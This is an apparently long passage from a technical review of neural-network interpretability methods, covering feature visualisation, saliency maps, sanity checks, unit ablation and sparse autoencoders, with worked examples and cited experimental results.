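The relabelling experiments are good evidence that standard classifiers rely on some non-robust features, but they don't show how much. The argument requires only some reliance, but the practical danger depends on the amount. If the features an explanation omits change the answer in only one case in a thousand, the explanation is still a reasonable summary.

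Springer and colleagues propose that many of these features may be fragments of familiar things, so it is less certain that people find them meaningless.

The premise about faithfulness is too strict. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that every explanation is an approximation. An explanation that correctly said a classifier uses ears, and that ears account for only half of its accuracy, would be incomplete but not misleading. An explanation misleads when it leaves something out without indicating that it has done so.

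The premises also do not establish the conclusion, because a feature that looks meaningless can still have a meaningful description, such as the average of 10,000 weak inputs. For photographs, the description might refer to a frequency band, such as the strength of all patterns that repeat every two to four pixels, or to a texture statistic, such as how often a bright pixel sits next to a dark one. Zhang and colleagues found that the standard network's accuracy dropped when they filtered out fine detail. People can understand that fact about the network even though they cannot read the detail by eye.

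Such descriptions are coarse, though. Thousands of different features could lie in the same frequency band, and knowing the band isn't enough to predict the network's answer for a new photograph. A more exact description might not be short, because a feature in a ResNet-50 is a calculation with millions of weights. The argument does not prove that meaningful and faithful explanations are impossible. It is most convincing for explanations that people have to understand by looking at them, and all three methods that Ilyas and colleagues named produce pictures.

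### Pictures pushed toward looking natural

In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), Mahendran and Vedaldi tried to find out what a network retains about a photograph. They took the list of numbers $\Phi_0$ that a chosen layer produces for the photograph and searched for an image $x$ that produces nearly the same list:

$$x^*=\underset{x}{\arg\min}\;\ell\big(\Phi(x),\Phi_0\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(x).$$

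Here $\Phi(x)$ is the layer's output for $x$, and the loss $\ell$ measures how far that output is from $\Phi_0$. The regulariser $\mathcal{R}$ is a penalty for looking unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. One of their regularisers stops pixel values from growing too large. The other is total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\mathcal{R}_{V^\beta}(x)=\sum_{i,j}\Big((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\Big)^{\beta/2}.$$

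With $\beta=2$ and a single row of 100 pixels, a sharp edge from black (0) to white (1) adds 1 to the penalty. A faint pattern whose brightness alternates by 0.1 between neighbouring pixels adds 99 × 0.01, or 0.99. By this measure, a pattern that a viewer might barely notice is nearly as unnatural as the outline of an object. If the network responds to the faint pattern, leaving it out raises the loss $\ell$, so whether it stays in the image depends on $\lambda$.

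The regulariser also adds detail. Mahendran and Vedaldi wanted it partly because classifiers may discard much of the low-level detail in an image, and restricting the search to natural-looking images restores some of it. The reconstruction can therefore contain detail that the network ignored and lack detail that it used. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a more cautious use of the method, which treats many reconstructions as a sample of the images that the network cannot tell apart. A strong regulariser would make that sample look more natural than it should.

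Feature visualisation replaces the target list with a single response. If $a(x)$ is the activation of the chosen part of the network, the program looks for

$$x^*=\underset{x}{\arg\max}\;a(x)-\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(x).$$

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) left out the penalty when they did this for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, and got what they call a "rubbish" example.

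The regulariser sometimes determines what the picture shows. *Feature Visualization* discusses making a picture of a class by raising either the class's own score or its probability, which the network computes by comparing that score with all the others. The easiest way to raise the probability is often to make the other classes unlikely, without adding anything that resembles the class itself. The article treats this as a problem and suggests correcting it with very strong regularisation, using a model that generates realistic images. But suppressing the alternatives is one way to make the network answer "bell pepper". A regulariser that replaces such an image with a lifelike pepper hides this fact about the network because of how the image looks, just as Ilyas and colleagues claimed. The article itself warns that viewers may not know which parts of a lifelike picture came from the regulariser.

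Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether feature visualisations show how a network handles real photographs. They made visualisations for the output classes of Inception-V1, an image-recognition network. Then they fed these back into the network and compared the activity in each layer with the activity that photographs of the same class produce. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

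The similarity was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, where the network processed a visualisation of a cat about as differently from a photo of a cat as it would a photo of a pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third. The mismatch extends beyond the earliest layers, where it would be harmless, into layers that researchers associate with parts of objects.

The pictures failed because they looked too unlike photographs, so a preference for natural-looking results does not explain the failure. A stronger preference might even raise the score. A method that returned a photograph of a cat would pass the check while revealing nothing about the network. Geirhos and colleagues therefore present passing the check as necessary for a good method, but not sufficient.

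They also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show anything. They added a small detector that distinguished photographs from visualisations with 99.49% accuracy. The altered unit still responds to feathers in photographs, but when the detector detects a visualisation in progress, it switches the unit to a different signal, so the search produces a doughnut or the *Mona Lisa*. Doing this to every unit in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second trick relies on visualisations activating units far more strongly than photographs do. They used it to give all 512 units in a layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

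Few people would tamper with a network in this way, but the trick works because of a general limit of visualisations. They show where a function is highest, and perhaps where it is lowest, but reveal little about its values in between. Suppose two features depend on two pixels, $a$ and $b$, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One feature is $0.9a+0.1b$ and the other is $0.1a+0.9b$. Both are highest when both pixels are white and lowest when both are black, so their visualisations are identical. But when $a$ is white and $b$ is black, the first feature equals 0.9 and the second equals 0.1.

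Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for many classes of function, including neural networks in general, knowing only a function's highest and lowest points does not guarantee better predictions of its value elsewhere than always guessing the midpoint. Guarantees are possible if a person already knows a lot about the function, for example that it is a straight line with one input. This limit does not depend on human preferences and would remain without the regulariser. They recommend using visualisations to suggest ideas about a network but not to confirm them.

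### Averaging the gradient

A saliency map made directly from the gradient usually looks noisy, with highlighted pixels scattered over the image. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed to clean it up by adding random noise to the image many times, computing a map for each noisy copy and averaging the maps:

$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}M_c(x+\varepsilon_i),\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

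$M_c(x)$ is the gradient of the score for class $c$, or how much that score changes with a tiny change in each pixel. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the usual reason for averaging these gradients, which is that the noise cancels while the main signal remains, but this reasoning assumes that whatever cancels was noise.

For a score $f$ with a single input, the average slope over noisy copies equals the slope of the average score:

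$$\mathbb{E}\big[f'(x+\varepsilon)\big]=\frac{d}{dx}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

With enough samples, SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a smoothed classifier, but people use the original, unsmoothed classifier. The smoothed classifier's score for an image is the average of the original classifier's scores over noisy copies of that image.

Suppose the score is $f(x)=x+0.1\sin(100x)$, a steady rise with a small, rapid ripple. Its slope is $1+10\cos(100x)$, which swings between −9 and 11. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, averaging gives

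$$\mathbb{E}\big[10\cos(100(x+\varepsilon))\big]=10\cos(100x)\cdot e^{-(100\times0.05)^2/2}=10\cos(100x)\cdot e^{-12.5}.$$

The factor $e^{-12.5}$ is about 0.0000037, so the ripple's contribution to the slope falls from as much as 10 to less than 0.00004. SmoothGrad would give a slope of 1 everywhere, as if the ripple did not exist. This happens because one full wave of the ripple is only 0.063 wide, so the noisy copies land on rising and falling parts about equally often.

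That result holds with unlimited samples. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their maps beyond 50 samples. In the toy example, 50 samples would leave a random error of about 1 in the slope, which is as large as the slope. The ripple would still affect the map by adding scatter, but a reader could learn nothing about the ripple from that scatter.

The omission matters when the input is close to the boundary between classes. Suppose the classifier outputs "cat" when $f(x)$ is above zero and "dog" otherwise. At $x=-0.04$, the steady part contributes −0.04 and the ripple 0.076, so the total is 0.036 and the output is "cat". Without the ripple, it would be "dog". If $x$ rises to −0.03, the score drops to −0.044 and the output changes to "dog", although a slope of 1 implies that raising $x$ favours "cat". The raw gradient at −0.04 is about −5.5, which correctly indicates that raising $x$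 slightly favours "dog".

The ripple decides the class whenever $x$ is between about 0.035 and 0.057 away from zero. If the inputs follow a bell curve centred on zero, this happens for fewer than 2% of them when the standard deviation is 1 and about 23% when it is 0.05. An adversary could make the ripple matter far more often. If a classifier added up thousands of these functions, one per pixel, an adversary who could shift every input by 0.03 could gain about 0.1 per input from the ripples but at most 0.03 from the steady parts.

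However, SmoothGrad hides features that vary rapidly, and some fragile features don't. For example, the average of 10,000 weak inputs is fragile, but it is a weighted sum, so its slope is the same everywhere and SmoothGrad's averaging doesn't change that slope. For the same reason, SmoothGrad would correctly show how heavily the leaf classifier relies on width. Ilyas and colleagues' claim is therefore true of SmoothGrad for only some non-robust features.

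Human preference influenced the maps through the settings Smilkov and colleagues chose, not through the averaging formula. They could not know which map was correct, so they judged maps partly by whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. They chose noise of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range because it balanced sharpness against preserving the image's structure. If a classifier used the background, this criterion would favour a less faithful map.

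They acknowledged that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, but thought it more likely that the gradient fluctuates in ways that mean little. When they gradually changed an image by an amount too small to see, the gradient for one pixel swung sharply, while the network's answer stayed correct throughout. The fluctuations did not decide the class in that case, but the change was random, and one that an adversary had designed might have given a different result.

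The noise SmoothGrad adds can also push pixel values outside the valid range, where the network's behaviour is irrelevant to real images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the noise left in SmoothGrad's maps to these out-of-range samples. It reports that this added noise can be as high as 12.62%, using a measure based on the probability of leaving the range.

### Maps that copy the photograph

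Guided backpropagation is an older method that produces much cleaner maps than the plain gradient. Many networks contain units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. To compute a gradient, a program works backwards from the class score, and at each ReLU it keeps the signal only if the unit's input was positive. Guided backpropagation also discards any negative signal, to keep only what raises the score.

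Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that this extra rule can turn the map into a copy of the input. Their theorem concerns a small, untrained convolutional network with random weights. The network compares each patch of the image with many filters, which are small patterns of weights. The ReLU keeps only the filters that match the patch at least slightly, and their average resembles the patch.

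In an ordinary gradient, each filter's contribution also has a random positive or negative weight from the next layer, so the contributions cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation removes the negative ones. The rest add up to the patch, and all the patches together rebuild the photograph:

$$s^{\text{GBP}}_k(x)\approx x,$$

where $s^{\text{GBP}}_k(x)$ is the map for class $k$. The right-hand side does not depend on $k$, so the map is the same whichever class the user asks about.

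The experiments matched the theorem. With 256 random filters, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable picture of a cat, and the plain gradient produced noise. The effect depends on the filters being small. In a network where every unit took the whole image as input, even 70,000 units gave a worse picture than 64 filters did in the convolutional network.

Training makes the map look more like an explanation. The trained filters drop patches without edges or other familiar patterns, so the background disappears and the animal remains. But the map keeps the same patches whatever the class. Nie and colleagues compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 ImageNet images. In both a trained and an untrained network, the two maps differed much less with guided backpropagation than with the plain gradient.

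They also made an adversarial example from a picture of a panda, which the network classified as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided map hardly changed. This test comes close to the 2019 claim, because the guided map did not show what had changed the network's answer. But this happened because the guided method copies most of the photograph, not because it favours recognisable features over fragile ones. It would also fail to show whether the network had used the panda's ears.

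In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this kind of observation into two general tests. The first test replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. This took 17 steps in Inception v3, another image-recognition network. If a map explains what the network learned, it should change as the learned weights are replaced. The second test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

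| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| GradCAM, a coarse map from the last convolutional layer | Map changes | Map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Changes, but still highlights most of the digit |
| Gradient multiplied by the image | Signs change, outline of the object remains | Signs change, outline of the object remains |

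SmoothGrad's maps also changed substantially when the labels were shuffled, so they depend on what the network learned, but they may not include everything it learned. In the toy example, doubling the steady part would double SmoothGrad's slope, while removing the ripple would leave it the same. A test that randomises all the weights cannot detect that a method omits one kind of feature.

Adebayo and colleagues found several causes for the failures. Multiplying the gradient by the image leaves the image visible in the map. If the background of a handwritten digit has the value zero, the product there is also zero, so even a random gradient outlines the digit. Convolutional networks also tend to produce maps that highlight edges, whether or not they have learned anything. The team showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.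 None of these mechanisms contains a human prior, but people overlooked them because an outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird".

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the random-weights test depends on the task, which qualifies the earlier verdict on guided backpropagation. It used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label. This is compatible with Nie and colleagues' account, since a network trained to name digits may learn filters that drop the shapes. Guided backpropagation can then show differences between two networks even if it shows little about how one network tells its classes apart.

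*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the random-weights test with eight methods. All the methods that leave the gradient calculation unmodified were sensitive to the weights, which again suggests that the extra rule causes the problem. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to HiT, an image classifier designed to show how much each patch contributes to the answer. The maps changed greatly after randomisation, and the paper concludes that they show what the model really sees. The test supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the learned weights.

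### Explanations that look like nonsense

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, deliberately used a method that doesn't favour sensible-looking results. It searches for a small set of pixels that still leads the network to give the same answer with high confidence when everything else is blanked out. For CIFAR-10, it blanks out one pixel at a time, always the one whose removal lowers the network's confidence least. The pixels that would be blanked out last form the explanation.

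They kept 5% of each CIFAR-10 image, about 51 of its 1,024 pixels. The results for a ResNet-18 were:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 95.2% |
| Full images | Chosen 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Full images | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Chosen 5% of pixels | Chosen 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

Four people who classified images from the chosen 5% of pixels were right 19.2% of the time, compared with about 94% for people viewing full CIFAR-10 images. The network was slightly more confident on these fragments than on the whole images. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, which occurs when a network classifies an input confidently even though people see nothing meaningful in it. They conclude that a faithful explanation should sometimes look like nonsense, and that explanation methods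 biased toward human expectations may mislead users into thinking a model works as intended.

That conclusion needs some caution, because a set of pixels that is enough to produce an answer may not be what the network used. There are a huge number of ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, and the search keeps a set that produces the answer. The network had also not been trained on images that were 95% blank. Two versions of the search found different sets of pixels for the same network, some concentrated along the borders, and both sets were sufficient.

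The fragments also transferred poorly to other networks. Those chosen with one ResNet-18 gave 94.8% accuracy with that network but only 25.8% with another ResNet-18 and 27.5% with a network of a different design. They may partly reflect the quirks of one network, like the adversarial bugs that Crawford and colleagues measured.

Carter and colleagues reply that the fragments contain real patterns in the data, since new networks trained on them did well on new fragments, even when the new network had a different design. But the fragments keep the pixels that best support the first network's own answer, so a new network could instead learn to infer that answer from which pixels remain, much as Wallace's second network learned from the first one's labels. The team selected pixels by the predicted class, which keeps the true label from leaking in directly, but the prediction matches the true label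 about 95% of the time.

Images that the networks classified wrongly had smaller sufficient sets than those they classified correctly. The networks were less confident in their wrong answers, so based on confidence alone, they should have needed more pixels to reach a given confidence level on those images. Training and testing with a random fifth of the pixels removed made the sufficient sets larger. It also lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images by one point and raised it on noisy and blurred images by five.

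On ImageNet, an average of 9% of the image was enough for Inception v3 to be at least 90% confident. Many of these pixels lay outside the object, and some made sense, such as bamboo for a giant panda, the shape of the plate and the table behind it for a pizza, and the sky for a traffic light. People can recognise and describe all of these, so an explanation that reported them could be both meaningful and faithful. Yet Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by whether they highlighted the object and not the background, and by that standard a map that marked the bamboo would count as worse than one that marked the panda.

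## Are the parts of a network that people can name the parts that matter?

A preference for sensible-looking results can shape an explanation before anyone draws a saliency map, because researchers must first choose which of a network's thousands of internal units to study. They usually choose units they can label, such as one that responds to dog heads. What they publish about those units may all be true, but it describes only the part of the network that people can interpret. If the units that nobody can label contribute as much to the network's predictions, the published account rests on an unrepresentative sample and omits much of how the network works.

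### Removing units one at a time

One way to check is to switch units off and see how much worse the network gets. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this with three networks: a small one for MNIST's handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They first scored each unit for class selectivity:

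$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{max}-\mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max}+\mu_{-max}}.$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class it responds to most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average activity for all other classes. A unit that responds only to frogs scores 1, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0.

Morcos and colleagues then fixed one unit's output at zero, a procedure called ablation, and measured how much the loss on test images rose. If selective units mattered most to the network's performance, removing them should raise the loss most. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to raise the loss less. Early layers produced most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relation.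 In the ImageNet network, removing selective units raised the loss no more than removing unselective ones. They concluded that studying highly selective units or making feature visualisations of single units may be misleading.

However, class selectivity is an imperfect measure of whether people can name what a unit detects. Suppose a CIFAR-10 unit responds equally to cats, dogs, deer and horses and to nothing else. People could call it a fur detector, but its class selectivity is only 0.5. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features like fur, so their result may not apply to such units.

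In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment but measured the loss of accuracy separately for each class. One of their networks was an AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responds to beds from its last convolutional layer lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Overall accuracy changed little because a loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

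For more than half the units in that layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. Zhou and colleagues agreed with Morcos and colleagues that removing selective units reduced overall accuracy less than removing other units, but found that it reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more. When they removed the ten units that mattered most to a class, its accuracy fell by more than 40 points on average, while removing units at random made almost no difference.

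Each class had only 200 test images, so picking the worst-hit of 365 classes partly picks out noise. But noise can't explain the whole result, because the damaged classes matched what the units responded to, and removing random combinations of units did less harm to whichever class was worst hit.

Selective units matter to particular classes, but this doesn't mean that other units matter less. Zhou and colleagues also measured nameability more directly, by comparing the area where a unit is active with human outlines of 1,198 visual concepts. This measure predicted the damage to the worst-hit class less well than class selectivity did.

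### Training for and against selective units

Ablation can also mislead. If several units in a network do the same job, removing one does little harm even when the job is essential. And a network that breaks without a certain unit might have performed well if it had never learned to rely on it.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training instead of the trained network. They added a term to the loss:

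$$\text{loss}=\mathcal{L}-\alpha\,\mu_{SI},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers and $\mu_{SI}$ is the average class selectivity of the network's units, leaving out the output layer. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity and a negative one penalises it. They trained 20 networks from different random starts for each setting.

With no reward or penalty for selectivity, a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny-ImageNet reached 51.6% accuracy with an average selectivity of 0.35. A penalty of $\alpha=-1$ cut selectivity to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. At $\alpha=-3$, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with no penalty. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at $\alpha=5$. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about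 20 lowered accuracy by roughly two percentage points.

A network could satisfy the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units into combinations of units. For example, it could spread the information about frogs over ten units, so that no single unit responds mainly to frogs but their weighted sum does. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos looked for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty increased, so the networks had not simply moved all their selectivity into combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the most selective combinations stayed about equally selective whatever the penalty, which suggests that some of the information in those layers did move from single units into combinations.

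*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a follow-up in which Leavitt and Morcos found that reducing units' class selectivity made networks more robust to natural kinds of image damage. Training networks to have one class per unit, so that the units are easy to label, would therefore probably make the networks worse. However, all these experiments used convolutional networks for image classification, and Leavitt and Morcos say the result may not carry over to other tasks.

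### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

If much of the information is in combinations of units, researchers need a way to find those combinations. Superposition makes this harder, because each unit then takes part in many features. A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations at one point in the first:

$$x=\sum_j a_j d_j+e.$$

The vector $x$ is the list of activations for one input. Each $d_j$ is a direction from a large learned dictionary, and $a_j$ is how strongly that direction is active. Most of the $a_j$ are zero for any one input. Each $a_j$ is a feature because it is a number computed from the input. People or language models try to label it by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The vector $e$ is the part of $x$ that the dictionary does not reproduce, and it has no label, so an account based on the dictionary leaves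 it out.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this leftover in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, language models made by Google and Meta. If a dictionary lacked just one direction, at right angles to all the others, the leftover would be the part of $x$ along that direction, and a linear formula could calculate it exactly from $x$. So they fitted the best linear formula for predicting the leftover $e$ from $x$. Depending on the autoencoder, the formula accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variation in $e$.

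The predictable part of the error may contain features that a larger dictionary would find. But in the middle layers, the remainder, called nonlinear error, stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, provided that the number of active directions stayed the same. New autoencoders trained on the nonlinear error alone reproduced it poorly, and the features they found were less interpretable.

Leaving out either part makes the language model's predictions worse. Engels and colleagues found that the model's loss increased in proportion to the size of the error. Some of the nonlinear error may consist of things that are easy to find elsewhere in the network, rather than features beyond human understanding. A better search for the active directions reduced this error very slightly, while information from autoencoders on earlier layers reduced it more.

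Researchers call the unexplained part of a network its "dark matter", but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that they have used the name for several different quantities, so their published figures aren't interchangeable.

Researchers most often score a dictionary by the share of variance in the activations that it reproduces. This score gives most weight to the features with the most variance, which may not be the ones the network uses most. In work from 2024 and a 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues found that simple features take up more of a network's representation than complex ones that the network uses equally. Suppose a simple feature takes the values 3 and −3 and an unrelated complex one takes 1 and −1. If the next layer multiplies the simple feature by 1/3 and the complex one by 1, they affect the output equally. But the simple feature makes up 90% of the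 variance, so a dictionary containing only that feature would score 90% while missing half of what determines the output. If simple features are also easier to name, the score would overstate how much of the network people can interpret.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much more extreme case. In the middle layers of the ten language models they studied, a single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance, because a few activations are enormous. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. The variance outside it is only about 0.11% of the total, so missing a third of it leaves just 0.04% of the total unexplained.

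The dominant direction also distorted judgements of which features matter. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the language model's loss rose when they set each one to zero, then retrained the autoencoder from another random start. In five of the models, 44 to 48 of the 50 highest-ranked features had no match in the new dictionary, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. One would expect features the model depends on to be easier to find again than random ones.

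Delisle and Tan propose that many sets of directions can add up to the dominant one, and that each training run settles on a different set. Each direction also points partly elsewhere, but these stray parts cancel out across the set. Removing one direction upsets the cancellation and damages the model, so the direction looks important. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and restored it afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features in the affected models recurred across training runs, but only 44% to 68% of features did across whole dictionaries.

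### Coffee, coffins and Morocco

A feature can recur reliably and still have the wrong name. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic reported that sparse autoencoders found interpretable features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and that turning a feature up or down changed what the model wrote in a predictable direction. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce this with public autoencoders for Llama 3.1. These autoencoders have about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. A language model had labelled each feature after reading passages that activated it.

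Some features behaved as their labels described. One labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When Ronge and colleagues amplified it and asked the model to continue "My favorite drink is", the model's answer changed from a margarita to coffee.

A feature labelled "references to coffee" also responded to the word "coffin", apparently because it tracks the letters "coff". When researchers turned the feature down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" where it had previously written "coffin". A feature labelled as about Morocco also responded to "morsel" and "morals". One labelled as about drinks such as wine and coffee did not respond to the word "coffee" on its own but did respond to "cup of poison". Another, supposedly about climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens, the words and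 word fragments that the model reads.

They also found five coffee features in a single layer, whose labels seemed to describe different aspects of coffee. For each label they chose ten matching terms, such as "WiFi" for the feature about cafés. The terms activated the matching feature more strongly than the other four in only two of the five cases, so the features were less distinct than their labels suggested.

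Ronge and colleagues looked for problems and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so their examples cannot show how common such failures are. They make a similar complaint about published successes, where researchers show their best features and leave the proportion of poor ones unclear. The features were labelled only by what they respond to, and Ronge and colleagues cite Anthropic's own finding that how strongly a feature responds to an input is a poor guide to its effect on the output.

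Ronge and colleagues argue that the "coff" feature undermines the claim that autoencoders extract human concepts. Yet the feature is recognisable in the sense that anyone can describe it correctly once they see the coffin examples, and steering confirms that description. The labelling method failed because it produced the most obvious meaning without testing it on enough other words.

### Asking people to point and describe

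Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, directly tested people's understanding of features. They compared six vision transformers, image networks that divide a picture into patches and combine information across them. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text.

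The team trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer or last but one of each model. To avoid choosing features because they looked sensible, they took 559 ImageNet photographs from different categories and selected the three features that contributed most to the classification of each. For every feature, participants saw an artificial image that activates it strongly, nine photographs that do so, and heatmaps of where in those photographs the feature was active. They then did one of two tasks:

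- In the localisability task, they clicked where they thought the feature would be active in a new photograph. A score of 50 means that the feature's activity at that point equalled its average over the picture, and 100 is the maximum.
- In the semanticity task, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The team used one model to score how well the description fitted the photographs (plausibility) and another to score how similar different people's descriptions were (agreement).

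The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The last column below shows how much of the variance in each model's activations the autoencoder reproduced.

| Model | Localisability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 71.5% |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 71.5% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 72.6% |
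| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 82.1% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 89.6% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 80.2% |

ViT-B, which is about the same size as the four foundation models, beat all of them on localisability, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident that they understood DINOv2's features, but they were worst at locating those features and agreed least on how to describe them. Studies in which researchers decide for themselves that a feature makes sense may therefore be unreliable.

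Colin and colleagues think foundation models may develop "superhuman" features, useful for the task but hard for people to understand. The comparison does not settle this, because ViT-B may have had an advantage. It learned from categories that people had chosen, and the test photographs came from a dataset organised by such categories. The gap between ViT-B and ViT-S, which both learned from labels, is also almost as wide as the gap between ViT-B and CLIP.

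The three models with the highest localisability are also the three whose autoencoders left out the most variance, between 27% and 29% (last column). If what an autoencoder misses tends to be hard to understand, those models would look more interpretable than they are. Colin and colleagues argue that reconstruction quality does not explain their results, since DINOv2 and DINOv3 have similar reconstruction figures but differ by almost nine points of localisability. That is a fair point about those two models, but differences in reconstruction quality could still affect the comparison with ViT-B.

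Models that performed better did not score higher on interpretability. Localisability had a rank correlation of −0.48 with accuracy on ImageNet and −0.54 with accuracy at dividing scenes into objects and surfaces, but neither was statistically significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent, but six models are too few to support this. Even a correlation of −0.77, between plausibility and performance on the scene-dividing task, was not significant. The data rule out a strong tendency for more capable models to be easier to understand, but they do not rule out a trade-off.

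Features concentrated in one part of the picture tended to be more interpretable. Concentration had a correlation of 0.91 with localisability and 0.82 with agreement. People find it easier to name something when they can see where it is. DINOv3's training encourages such local features, which may be why it did better than DINOv2.

### A quiz that people could pass without understanding

Colin and colleagues designed new tasks because they distrusted the one Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used in *Scale alone does not improve mechanistic interpretability in vision models*. That study tested 80 features in each of nine models. Participants saw images that activated a feature strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. The results suggested that more capable models are not necessarily easier to understand.

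People can sometimes answer this quiz correctly by elimination. If all the weak images show corn and one of the new images does too, they can choose the other without knowing what the feature detects. In a control experiment, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the feature. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on features from a ResNet-50 and 53.6% on features from the transformer ViT-B/32.

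In the original study, the ResNet-50 scored higher than the transformer, 83% to 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's control score and find the opposite order, with the transformer 27 points above its baseline and the ResNet-50 23 points above. But this reversal depends on using subtraction. The ResNet-50's participants could have gained at most 40 points over their baseline, and the transformer's about 46. Both groups achieved between 57% and 58% of their possible gain. The control experiment therefore makes the original ranking unreliable but doesn't establish the opposite one.

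### Mixtures, mistakes and non-human features

An unnamed part of a network might be a mixture of nameable features, a product of faulty measurement, or a feature that people cannot recognise. If it is a mixture, it should split into correctly labelled features when researchers use a better dictionary. If the measurement is faulty, the result should change when they change the tool but not the network, as Delisle and Tan's list of important features did. If people cannot recognise the feature, it should reappear in new dictionaries and affect the output, and people should still fail to recognise it after seeing plenty of examples.

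Many unnamed units are probably mixtures of features, because autoencoders find features like the multilingual coffee one in activations where no single unit has a clear meaning. But the nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues measured has not been separated into such features so far.

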